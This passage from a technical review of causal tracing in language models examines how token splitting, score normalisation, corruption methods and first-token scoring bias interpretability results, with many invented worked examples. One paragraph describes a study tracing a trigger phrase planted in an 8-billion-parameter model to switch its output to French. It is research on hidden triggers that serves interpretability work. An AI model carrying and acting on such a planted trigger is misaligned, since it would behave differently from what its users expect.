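| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The patch restores 0.20 of probability for both A and B, but A's recovery is twice as high because A lost half as much probability. C has a larger indirect effect than A, but A has a higher recovery. Both rankings are correct, because the indirect effect is the amount of probability restored and recovery is that amount as a share of the probability lost.

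Splitting a word can increase or decrease the total effect. If the model is less sure of a fact when the name is split, the clean probability falls, so the total effect shrinks and recovery goes up for the same gain. Kaplan and colleagues' test with capital cities gives some reason to expect this, since the model answered slightly less accurately when the country's name was in two pieces. But noise on three embeddings may do more damage than noise on one, which would increase the total effect and lower recovery. The net change has to be measured for each set of prompts.

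Researchers often use division to correct for differences between prompts. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), by Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, divides by the total effect to make prompts with different clean probabilities comparable. This works as long as the noise does similar damage to each name. In an invented example, two names each have a clean probability of 0.90 and a patched probability of 0.50, but the noise reduces the first to 0.10 and the second to 0.30. Their recoveries are 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 and 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. Restoring the state gives both names the same probability, so the scores differ only because the noise did less damage to the second name.

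Leaving out the division doesn't solve the problem, because the scores are then higher for names with a larger total effect, even when the patch repairs the same share of the damage. If it repairs half the damage for every name, the indirect effect is 0.20 when the total effect is 0.40, and 0.40 when the total effect is 0.80. But dividing makes the score sensitive to noise when the total effect is very small. With a total effect of 0.04, a random change of 0.01 in the patched probability changes recovery by 0.25.

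Within one prompt, every state's recovery score has the same denominator, so dividing by it can't change which position scores highest, though it can change how many positions pass a fixed threshold. With a recovery threshold of 0.30, the state restored for name A counts as influential and the one for name B doesn't, although restoring each one recovered the same amount of probability.

### The highest score among several positions

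Some analyses reduce a grid to one number by taking the highest score. Hase and colleagues, for example, take the maximum over all prompt tokens at each layer. A name split into more pieces has more positions, so its maximum is more likely to be high by chance.

The size of this bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that no position has a true effect, and that each measured score is independent random error, normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation s. For two scores X and Y,

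max(X, Y) = (X + Y) / 2 + |X − Y| / 2

The first term averages 0. The difference X − Y has standard deviation s√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π). Half of that gives

E[max(X, Y)] = s / √π ≈ 0.56s

For n positions the general formula is

E[max] = s ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where the integral runs over all values of x, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Numerical integration gives the second column below. The third uses an invented s of 0.05, and the last is the chance that at least one score exceeds 2s, or 0.10 in this example, although all true effects are 0:

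| Positions | Expected maximum | Expected maximum if s = 0.05 | Chance that some score exceeds 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.028 | 4% to 5% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 0.042 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.03s | 0.051 | 9% |
| 6 | 1.27s | 0.063 | 13% |

Taking the maximum therefore raises the scores of names split into more pieces, and with a fixed threshold it also wrongly adds positions to the influential set.

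Real scores are unlikely to be independent. Researchers usually apply the same draw of noise when they test each position, so an unusually harmless draw raises all the scores together. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Averaging ten independent noise draws also reduces the bias, because it divides s by √10, or about 3.2. The bias matters mainly for traces with weak or scattered effects and becomes negligible when one position is far ahead. For example, if the last piece has a true recovery of 0.60, the others have 0 and s is 0.05, the maximum will almost always be the score at the last piece.

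Figures from Meng and colleagues show how much selection can add in practice. For each kind of restoration, they report the average probability of the correct answer at the best fixed place in the grid and at the best place chosen separately for each text. The average probability was 8.47% in the corrupted runs and 27.0% in the clean runs.

| Restored | Places compared | Best fixed place | Best place for each text | Difference |
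|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Layers at the last subject token | 15.0% | 19.5% | 4.5 points |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Whole grid | 15.0% | 23.6% | 8.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Whole grid | 16.5% | 19.4% | 2.9 points |

The 15.0% for a single state is the doubtful figure mentioned earlier. If 17.2% is the correct value, choosing the layer for each text still adds about 2.3 points.

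The first row compares the 48 layers of a single position. There are 48 however the name is split, so this row shows the effect of selection alone. The other two rows come from the whole grid, which gains 48 cells with each additional piece. Meng and colleagues note that in an individual text some window of MLP outputs typically comes close to restoring the original prediction. On average the best window recovers (23.6 − 8.47) / (27.0 − 8.47) = 82% of the lost probability, compared with 35% at the best fixed place. Some of that gap probably comes from picking the highest of several hundred noisy numbers.

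Some of the gap between each fact's maximum effect and the average at a fixed layer may be real. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the decisive layer truly varies between facts, an average at any fixed layer understates the typical effect, and the maximum for each fact is closer to the truth. Random error would also scatter the peaks, so the spread alone doesn't show that the decisive layer varies. A researcher could choose the best place using half of the noise draws and measure its effect with the other half, so that luck in the choice wouldn't inflate the measurement.

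### Averages over first, middle and last tokens

Averaging results over many prompts requires a common set of token positions. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tokens of each prompt into six groups: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after the subject, the last token of the prompt, and the tokens between those two. Monea and colleagues use essentially the same groups. They suit subjects of three or more tokens, because a two-token subject has no middle token and the only token of a one-token subject is both first and last.

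The rule for one-token subjects can change the result considerably. Suppose that a researcher averages ten prompts at an early layer. Four subjects are single tokens with a recovery of 0.90. The other six have three pieces, with recoveries of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30 at the first, middle and last piece (all invented). There are at least three ways to average them:

| One-token subjects count as | First | Middle | Last |
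|---|---|---|---|
| Both first and last | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Last only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Neither (left out) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Under the rule in the top row, the first token of the subject looks influential. Its high score comes entirely from one-token names, which have no separate first token. In the six split names, the first piece has very little effect. The rule therefore raises the average for the first token and can add a position to the influential set. Counting one-token names only as last tokens avoids this, but still raises the average for the last token.

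Published descriptions often don't state the rule for one-token subjects. Neither Saynova and colleagues nor Monea and colleagues mention them where they define their groups. The README of *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the code that accompanies the original causal-tracing paper, explains how to trace a single statement but not how to group positions for an average. Anyone who reuses an averaging script should check the rule in the code before interpreting the "first" and "last" curves.

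The mix of names also affects the early layers of an average trace. If a share q of the subjects are single tokens, and the last piece of a split subject has a recovery of r at layer 0, the average for the last subject token at that layer is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × r

As a made-up example, with r = 0.06, the average early recovery score is 0.44 if the tokeniser keeps 40% of the names whole and 0.15 if it keeps 10% whole. Two models could therefore handle names in the same way and still produce different early curves for the same prompts, because one has a larger vocabulary and keeps more names whole.

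The middle group has a different weakness, because only names with at least three pieces contribute to it, and longer names contribute more scores. Suppose a three-piece name has one middle score of 0.20, and a six-piece name has four middle scores of 0.02 each (invented numbers). Pooling all five scores gives an average of 0.06, while averaging within each name first gives 0.11. Pooling lowers the result here because the longer name has the lower scores, but it would raise the result if the longer name had the higher scores.

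One part of a sample can dominate a group average, as an experiment by Saynova and colleagues shows. They sorted factual prompts by whether the model seemed to recall the exact fact, rely on a heuristic (for example, that a person with a Korean-sounding name comes from Korea) or guess. In GPT-2 XL, only prompts with exact recall had a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. When the researchers mixed 330 of these with 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses, the average still had this peak, although 67% of the sample came from groups without a clear one. One-token and split names could be mixed in the same way without anyone noticing.

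The two distinctions may overlap in that experiment, so some of the contrast between recall and heuristics might come from splitting. The heuristic prompts contain made-up names from a name generator, while the exact-recall prompts concern subjects popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact. Tokenisers probably split the made-up names into more pieces, and the datasets are not described as matched by number of tokens. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL also has 1,322 prompts about only 191 facts, so how a few dozen names split could influence its average.

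The same concern applies to a small classifier that Saynova and colleagues trained to sort prompts into these three kinds and a fourth kind without factual answers. Its inputs were the effects at the first subject token, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, against 25% for random guessing. If the token in a one-token subject counts as both first and last, two of the three inputs are identical. The classifier could then detect one-token subjects, and some of its accuracy might come from this.

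### Restoring all the pieces together

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by restoring all of the name's pieces at once. At layer 0 this removes all of the noise, so recovery is 1 whether the name has one piece or six. Above layer 0, the intervention grows with the number of pieces. Restoring a three-piece name puts back three states at each layer, or 30 over a window of ten layers, compared with 10 for a one-piece name.

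Putting back more states usually raises the score, because fewer damaged ones remain for later positions to draw on. It doesn't always, since a restored state can have a negative effect. The size of the increase is hard to predict from the scores of the separate pieces. Monea and colleagues, who restore groups of states together, point out that the effects of individual states don't simply add up to the effect of the group. Two invented cases for a name in two pieces show how the sum can be wrong in either direction:

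| Recovery | First piece alone | Last piece alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pieces are combined | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After the pieces are combined | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In the early layer, the model needs both pieces of the name and can do little with only one. In the later layer, the last piece already represents most of the name, so the first piece adds little.

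Dividing the score by the number of restored states doesn't make names comparable either. If a one-token name and a three-token name both reach a recovery of 0.90, their scores per state are 0.90 and 0.30. The model regained the same share of the lost probability in both cases, and the second score is lower only because the name has more tokens.

The shape of the restored group also affects the score. Monea and colleagues restored a whole column, meaning every layer at one position, in a single step. For a one-token subject, this undoes the corruption completely if the column includes the embedding. For a three-piece subject, restoring the column at the last piece leaves two noisy columns that later positions can still attend to, so the score will tend to be lower. Splitting a subject therefore tends to lower the score when one column is restored and raise it when the whole span is restored.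 Their method also allows rectangular groups, such as two positions by two layers. A group two positions wide covers a one-token name and a neighbouring word, all of a two-piece name, or part of a three-piece name.

A span has only one score, which doesn't show which of its pieces matter. If a researcher later turns an influential span back into a list of positions, the list will include every piece. In the later layer of the invented example, it would include the first piece, even though the last piece alone accounts for 0.85 of the 0.90.

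## Does the way the subject is corrupted change the result?

The corruption method changes the result considerably. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the middle-layer peak at the last subject token was two to five times higher when they corrupted the subject with random noise than when they swapped it for another name. Splitting also affects noise corruption, because each token in a name receives its own noise.

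### How the noise grows with the number of pieces

Gaussian noising adds an independent random vector to each piece's embedding. Suppose that an embedding has d components and the noise has a standard deviation of ν. The square of each noise component then averages ν². A name in k pieces has kd noisy components, so the expected squared size of the whole disturbance is

E[‖ε₁‖² + … + ‖εₖ‖²] = kdν²

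A name in three pieces therefore receives three times as much squared noise as a name in one piece. Researchers choose the noise level ν for each model and don't adjust it for k, the number of pieces in a name. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX to match the size of the embeddings, and Park and Jo measured the spread of subject embeddings separately in each of their models. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also sets the noise at three standard deviations.

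More noise can increase the total effect, but not necessarily in proportion to kdν². In the Space Needle trace from Hase and colleagues, the corrupted probability is already 0.001, so extra noise could increase the total effect by at most 0.001. Some pieces also matter more than others. If the model identifies Mitsubishi Electric mainly by "Mitsubishi", noise on "Electric" adds to the total noise but lowers the probability little further.

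Splitting a name could make it more robust to noise. If a later position takes an equal average of k noisy states, the independent errors partly cancel, and the expected squared size of the noise in the average is dν²/k. This helps when the pieces carry overlapping information, because averaging then preserves the signal. But noise also changes which positions receive attention, so the benefit may not appear in a real model.

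Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise in GPT-2 XL. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the embeddings, and the second column follows from the definitions:

| Noise | Expected squared size per piece | Average total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3σ | 9dσ² | 18.6 points |
| Uniform between −3σ and 3σ | 3dσ² | Smaller, but enough for tracing |
| Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real embeddings | About dσ², plus the squared mean | Smaller, but enough for tracing |
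| Gaussian, σ | dσ² | Very small |

The last two kinds of noise are about the same size apart from the mean, but only one did enough damage for tracing. The direction of the noise evidently matters as well as its size, so kdν² alone isn't enough to predict the total effect.

A researcher could keep the total noise constant by dividing ν by √k. Each piece of a nine-piece name would then receive noise of only one standard deviation, the level at which Meng and colleagues found indirect effects hard to detect. Recovery would also become unstable, as it does whenever the total effect is very small. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) clips the extremes of its recovery curves for this reason.

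### Swapping the name for another one

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with symmetric token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts selected from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and each served once as the clean prompt and once as the replacement. In the noise condition, the researchers added noise to the subject as Meng and colleagues had. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

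In GPT-2 XL, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but the peak hardly stood out under token replacement, whether the effect was measured by probability or by logit difference (the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer). The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement across windows of three, five and ten layers. GPT-2 Large showed a similar contrast.

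Zhang and Nanda explicitly don't claim that the noised results are illusory or overly inflated. They also found the reverse pattern when GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, where token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. The researchers used only small numbers, up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication, because the tokeniser splits large ones. The two experiments also differ in model, task and restored position (the last token of the prompt in the arithmetic tasks), so they don't establish that noise exaggerates peaks only when words are split.

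The corruption method also affects how far the last subject token stands out from the middle ones. For GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

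Noise raised the peak at the last token, but it also made the middle tokens look relatively more important. When the researchers combined noise with logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger total. In a split name, these tokens may be fragments with no meaning of their own. Whether they appear in a list of influential positions can therefore depend on the corruption method and the metric.

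This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because Zhang and Nanda didn't vary how a given name was split or report results by the number of pieces, k. Token replacement also doesn't remove the dependence on k. If the old and new pieces at each position were independent draws from d-dimensional embeddings with standard deviation σ, their expected squared difference would be 2dσ² per piece, or 2kdσ² for the whole name. Noise at three standard deviations gives 9kdσ², so the disturbance grows with k in both cases. The more important difference is that the replacement pieces form a real name, which the model can put together in the usual way, while the noisy pieces don't.

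### Does noise disrupt normal processing?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any it encountered in training. Their evidence comes from the smallest GPT-2 and a task with one-token names, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean prompts they gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved as before but attended to "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21).

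The researchers then restored the states of the heads that normally steer this attention. This recovered the model's preference for "Mary" completely under token replacement (a normalised score of 1.04) but only partly under noise (0.49). The noise had evidently damaged more than the information about who was giving the book.

Since these names were single tokens, noise can disrupt attention even when no word is split. The disruption could be worse in a split name, because attention has to match the last piece to the earlier ones. Kamoda and colleagues found that in GPT-2's first layer this match depends on the embeddings of both pieces, which the noise corrupts. Restoring a state from before the model has combined the pieces would then recover little, while a state restored later would already represent the whole name. Noise might therefore make recovery rise more steeply between early and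 middle layers than token replacement does. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which traced split names under both methods.

Token replacement avoids unnatural inputs, but it can still produce unnatural patched runs. If a researcher restores the state at "Tower" in the Kinkakuji prompt, the later positions receive parts of two landmarks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that a single state can also become unnatural when it combines components of different natural states. Suppose all natural states lie inside a circle of radius 1. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes earlier work on when such departures are harmless and concentrates on the cases in which they mislead.

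Researchers still use both methods. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, swapped a single noun, verb or adjective in each prompt. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) rejects noise because it creates unnatural states. It compares several alternatives, including a form of token replacement, in a model that generates mathematical formulas.

### Restoring several layers at once

The height of a peak also depends on how many layers the researcher restores together. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The two usually differed by at least 20%, whichever corruption method they used. When they restored one layer at a time, neither method gave a strong middle-layer peak. They suggest that a window may keep corrupted information from flowing back in between the restored layers, or that the layers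 may jointly perform a computation that none can perform alone.

Both explanations could apply to a split word. By Busigin and Pinter's measure, GPT-2 XL takes until layer 14 or 17 to assemble a word split into three or four pieces. The ten-layer window that Meng and colleagues plotted at layer 15 covers layers 11 to 20. It can therefore include both the layers that finish assembling a name and later layers that might recall the fact. The later MLP outputs in the clean run already depend on the complete name, so restoring them gives the corrupted run the result of the assembly without repeating it.

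Windows also make an effect harder to locate. A contribution confined to layer 14 would appear in every window that includes it, from the one plotted at layer 9 to the one plotted at layer 18. A peak at layer 17 could therefore come from recall at that layer or from assembly at layer 14.

Restoring components one at a time has the opposite weakness, because a process spread over many of them may leave no large effect anywhere. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a trigger phrase during training. The phrase, three Latin words of three pieces each, switches the model's output from English to French. The researchers replaced the embeddings of all nine pieces with noise and restored the clean state at the last piece, layer by layer. Recovery rose along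 an S-shaped curve as the model combined the pieces in layers 3 to 7. No single attention head contributed more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

Restoring all nine positions recovered about 100% from layer 0, as expected. The trigger is at the end of the prompt, so the model predicts the next token from the position of the trigger's last piece. The upper-layer results of this trace therefore aren't comparable with those for a name in the middle of a sentence.

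The amount of noise may affect these joint effects too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the indirect effect of one component also includes its interactions with others. These interactions grow with the distance between the clean state and the one it replaces, and they are negligible where the model behaves almost linearly between the two. Noise on several pieces could increase this distance, and therefore the share of a score that comes from interactions rather than from the restored state alone. The size of the increase depends on how much of the disturbance reaches that state.

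### Corrupting the token after the subject

In the standard procedure, the last subject token is also the last corrupted token. The peak might therefore mark where the noise ends, regardless of what the name means. To test this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, which would be "is" in the Space Needle prompt.

The peak stayed at the last subject token, both in individual traces and in averages, so it does not simply mark the last corrupted token. MLPs also still had a pronounced effect there. The effects were somewhat smaller, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation between the subject and the answer.

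The check doesn't show whether the peak marks the assembled name or the recall of a fact, since the state at "le" represents the name with or without noise on "is". It also doesn't change how the name is split into pieces, so it can't distinguish the end of a split word from the end of a multi-word name.

### Names at the start of a prompt

The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, so other tokens never update its state through attention, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Later tokens nevertheless attend to it heavily, regardless of its meaning, and researchers call this an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sink keeps the model from mixing information between positions too much.

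Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the attention sink in the smallest GPT-2 on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. In most layers, tokens in the second half of the text gave an average of 0.563 of their attention to the first position. Removing the first token's own embedding left this almost unchanged at 0.561. Replacing the first position's position vector with that of the second reduced it to 0.017. In this model, the sink depends on the position vector and hardly at all on the word.

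This could make noise and token replacement give different results for a name that opens the prompt. Meng and colleagues added their noise to the sum of a piece's embedding and its position vector, so the noise may disturb the sink as well as the name. Token replacement leaves the position vector intact. Under noise, restoring the first piece of a split name might repair the sink and raise the score, even if that piece carries little information about the subject. Ran-Milo and colleagues didn't test this kind of noise, so the size of the effect is unknown.

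Failures in model editing are further evidence that the first position is abnormal. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced with causal tracing, changes a fact by altering the weights of one MLP. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) investigates cases in which a single edit ruined the whole model. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all of these cases had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from about 69 to more than 26,000 in the worst case.

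The direct cause was an inconsistency in the editing code, which combined vectors for the subject with and without preceding text. This was harmful because these vectors differ greatly when the subject comes first. Yang and colleagues compared vectors inside the MLP at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, close to the tracing peak. The vectors for different first tokens were nearly alike, with an average distance of 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. Before layer 8, they had been about as varied as the others. The abnormality disappeared when the researchers put random text before the subject.

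Splitting a name can move its last token out of this unusual first position. If a one-token name opens the prompt, that token is also the last subject token, and its middle-layer state may contain little that distinguishes it from other names, so restoring that state could have a weak effect. If the tokeniser splits the same name in two, the last piece is in second position, where a middle-layer state can represent the name normally. The split could therefore raise the score at the last subject token without any change in the facts stored in the model. This remains a prediction, because Yang and colleagues studied editing rather than tracing.

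A start token, which some tokenisers add before every text, also moves the name out of first position. The edits that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse did the same to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral only after Yang and colleagues removed the start token. Zhang and Nanda don't say whether they used one, but the lengths they list for their sample prompts suggest they did, since "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has ten pieces in GPT-2's tokeniser and the longest listed length is 11. If so, the subject isn't in first position even in their prompts that open with a name, such as "Schreckhorn belongs to the continent of".

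## What happens when the answer is split into pieces?

Most tracing studies score only the next token, so a split answer is scored by its first piece. This can make measured recovery too low or too high. A real effect can be missing from the score if the right and wrong answers begin with the same piece. A short first piece that begins many words can also regain probability when the model hasn't recovered the full answer. Splitting the answer adds no columns to the grid, because the answer isn't part of the prompt, but it means that P in the recovery formula is the probability of the first piece, not the whole answer.

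### What the first piece can miss

Zhang and Nanda define three scores for a patched run: the probability of the answer, the logit difference, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole prediction is from its prediction in the clean run. All three use only the prediction for the token right after the prompt. The logit difference is LD = logit(r) − logit(r′), where r is the right answer and r′ is the wrong answer, and LD replaces P in the recovery calculation.

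Suppose the clean prompt is "Manchester is a city in the" and the researcher replaces "Manchester" with "Chicago". The answers, "United Kingdom" and "United States", both start with the token "United", so r and r′ are the same and LD is 0 in all three runs. Recovery is then 0/0, which is undefined, whichever state the researcher restores.

The other two scores don't help much. "United" is still the right continuation after the swap, so its probability hardly changes and the total effect is close to 0. The KL divergence is also close to 0 if both prompts lead to nearly the same prediction. With noise instead of a swap, the probability of "United" might fall from 0.70 to 0.20 and return to 0.60 after a patch (invented values). Recovery would be 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, even if the model would go on to write "United States".

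A short first piece can cause the opposite error. Suppose that a tokeniser cuts "Tbilisi" into "T" and "bilisi", and that "T" also begins many other place names. In this invented example, a patch restores the model's expectation of some name with "T" but not the name itself:

| Score | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "T" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
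| Probability of "bilisi" after "T" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.570 | 0.005 | 0.060 | 0.10 |

How often answers share a first piece depends on the question. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its first token matched the first token of the true answer. To estimate the risk of false positives, they counted the different first tokens among the answers to each of 47 kinds of question. In 26 of these, every answer had its own first token in all three models. Some of the others had many overlaps:

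| Question | Different answers | Different first tokens, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL | Different first tokens, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's father | 968 | 400 | 377 |
| A person's mother | 962 | 380 | 307 |
| A person's university | 69 | 37 | 35 |
| A president's year of birth | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| A company's headquarters | 163 | 163 | 152 |

Different answers can share a first token. Many university names start with "University of", and LLaMA's tokeniser splits years into digits, so every birth year in the set starts with the token "1". Hernandez and colleagues describe their percentages as the share of answers that the first token identifies uniquely, but they divide the number of different first tokens by the number of answers, which overstates the share. For the birth years in LLaMA, they report 6.7% (1 in 15), but the correct share is 0% because all the years have the same first token.

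A researcher can screen out some overlaps in advance. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which gives models the first token of an answer as a hint, pairs two questions only if neither hint could begin any accepted answer to the other. This rule would exclude the pair of Manchester and Chicago. It wouldn't help with the Tbilisi example, where "T" competes with names outside the pair.

### Ways to score more of the answer

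The simplest remedy is to keep only facts with one-token answers, so that the next-token probability P(a₁) is the probability of the whole answer. This filter shrinks the sample and favours common names. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) grouped correctly recalled facts by answer length. If each fact is counted by the first token of its answer, GPT-2 XL had 1,385 facts with one-token answers and 383 with answers of two or three tokens, so the filter would remove 22% of this sample. In Llama 3 8B it would remove 1,439 of 3,307 facts, or 44%.

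To keep split answers, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of all T pieces:

P(a) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(a_T | x, a₁, …, a_T−1)

Here x is the prompt. The researcher appends the answer to the prompt and reads off the probability of each piece given the correct earlier ones, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge in language models, uses this product and also its T-th root, which corrects for length. Researchers often add up logarithms instead of multiplying, and the choice affects recovery. In the next example, also invented, the answer has two pieces, and the second piece has a probability of 0.99 in the clean run, 0.95 in the corrupted run and 0.98 in the patched run, given the first:

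| Score | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece only | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Product | 0.792 | 0.048 | 0.392 | 0.46 |
| Square root of the product | 0.890 | 0.218 | 0.626 | 0.61 |
| Logarithm of the product | −0.23 | −3.05 | −0.94 | 0.75 |

Every row uses the same three runs. Taking roots or logarithms stretches differences between small probabilities, so the same patch appears to restore more.

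The product adds little to the first piece here because the second piece is nearly certain even in the corrupted run. Given "Seat", a model can predict "tle" from spelling, without using facts about the Space Needle. The later pieces of an answer therefore often test whether the model can finish a word. The product matters a great deal in the Tbilisi example because "T" leaves many continuations open.

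Gupta and colleagues found signs of this in the layers where each token of an answer emerges. They used a trained readout to estimate, at every layer, which token the model would predict. For three-token answers in Pythia 6.9B, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. One-token answers emerged at around layer 15.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more computation because the model has to anticipate the rest. Token frequency could also explain part of the difference, since one-token answers tend to be common strings, and they also find that frequent tokens become the top prediction in earlier layers. Under either explanation, the late site that causal tracing identifies at the end of the prompt might shift between one-token and split answers, though Gupta and colleagues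 didn't use causal tracing to test this.

Correcting for length can also reverse a preference between two answers. Suppose a one-piece answer and a three-piece answer both have a probability of 0.05, and the longer answer's last two pieces are certain once the first is given. The natural logarithm of both probabilities is −3.00. Dividing by the number of pieces leaves the short answer at −3.00 but moves the long one to −1.00, so the model seems to prefer the long answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), a study of interventions that push a model's internal states in a chosen direction, uses this per-piece average for answers of several tokens.

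Another option is to compare two answers at the first piece where they differ. If a and b share the pieces c and then continue with a_k and b_k, the score is

D = log P(a_k | x, c) − log P(b_k | x, c)

For the two countries, c is "United", and D compares "Kingdom" with "States", so it can measure the effect that was invisible at "United". Since both probabilities come from the same prediction, D equals the difference between the two tokens' logits. If the probabilities of "Kingdom" and "States" are 0.90 and 0.08 in the clean run, 0.10 and 0.88 in the corrupted run, and 0.60 and 0.38 in the patched run (these numbers are also invented), then D is 2.42, −2.17 and 0.46. Recovery is 2.63 / 4.60 = 0.57.

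This score requires a specific wrong answer, which noise doesn't provide. It also leaves out everything after the first difference. Appending "United" changes the experiment too, because the model now makes the relevant prediction one position later, with a strong hint about the answer already in its input. A patch that helps the model choose between "Kingdom" and "States" may not help it name a country in the first place.

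Finally, the researcher can have the model generate text and measure the share of outputs that contain an accepted form of the answer. That share replaces P in the recovery formula. The method also counts answers that start after the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two problems with first-token scoring in multiple-choice tests. A model may begin with "I believe the answer is" and name its choice later, or it may begin with "A" as an article, which first-token scoring would count as option A.

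Generated text is a coarse measure, though. If the model always writes its most likely token, a patch that raises the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.30 doesn't change the text when another token is still more likely. The researcher also has to decide which variants of a name count as correct. Generating text takes considerable computing time too, because writing five tokens for each of the 252 cells in the Space Needle grid requires 1,260 predictions instead of 252.

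### What recent patching studies do

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, scored complete answers. They studied how two models that process both images and text read the height of a bar in a chart, where the answer is a number of up to two digits. If a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, the answers 30 and 35 share their first piece, just as the two countries do. For each run, they added up the log probabilities of all pieces of an answer, S(a), and took the margin between the original answer and the one for the altered chart:

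M = S(original) − S(altered)

They then calculated recovery from the three margins. If both answers start with the same pieces, those pieces cancel in M, so the margin for 30 and 35 depends only on the second digit. Any constant advantage of a shorter answer appears in all three margins, so it cancels in the recovery score. Niu and colleagues kept only cases in which both models answered the original and the altered chart correctly, so their results cover only successful readings. They also checked that no denominator was close to 0.

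In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) still measured only the next token but changed the prompt. They patched states between pairs of CounterFact prompts and recorded whether the model's most likely next token changed. To keep the next tokens distinct, they listed possible answers in the prompt, such as "France or Spain or UK or Italy or Egypt or unknown". Writing "UK" instead of "United Kingdom" avoids sharing a first word with "United States". But because the prompt contains the right answer, the model can select it from the list instead of producing it from memory. A patch can also affect the output through the positions of the listed answers.

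*Reason to Rote* (2025) avoids split answers in one of its two tasks by adding every answer to the vocabulary as a single token. In the other task, it scores the first answer token. Adding tokens works when researchers train the model on the task, but it is less suitable for facts the model has already learned from ordinary text, because a new token has no link to that knowledge until further training creates one.

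First-token scoring is also still used for questions with several correct answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies how a model lists such answers without repeating itself, and measures the logit of each answer's first token. If two of the answers are San Diego and San Francisco, and both start with the token "San", this logit can't show whether the model is suppressing the city it has already named or promoting the next one.

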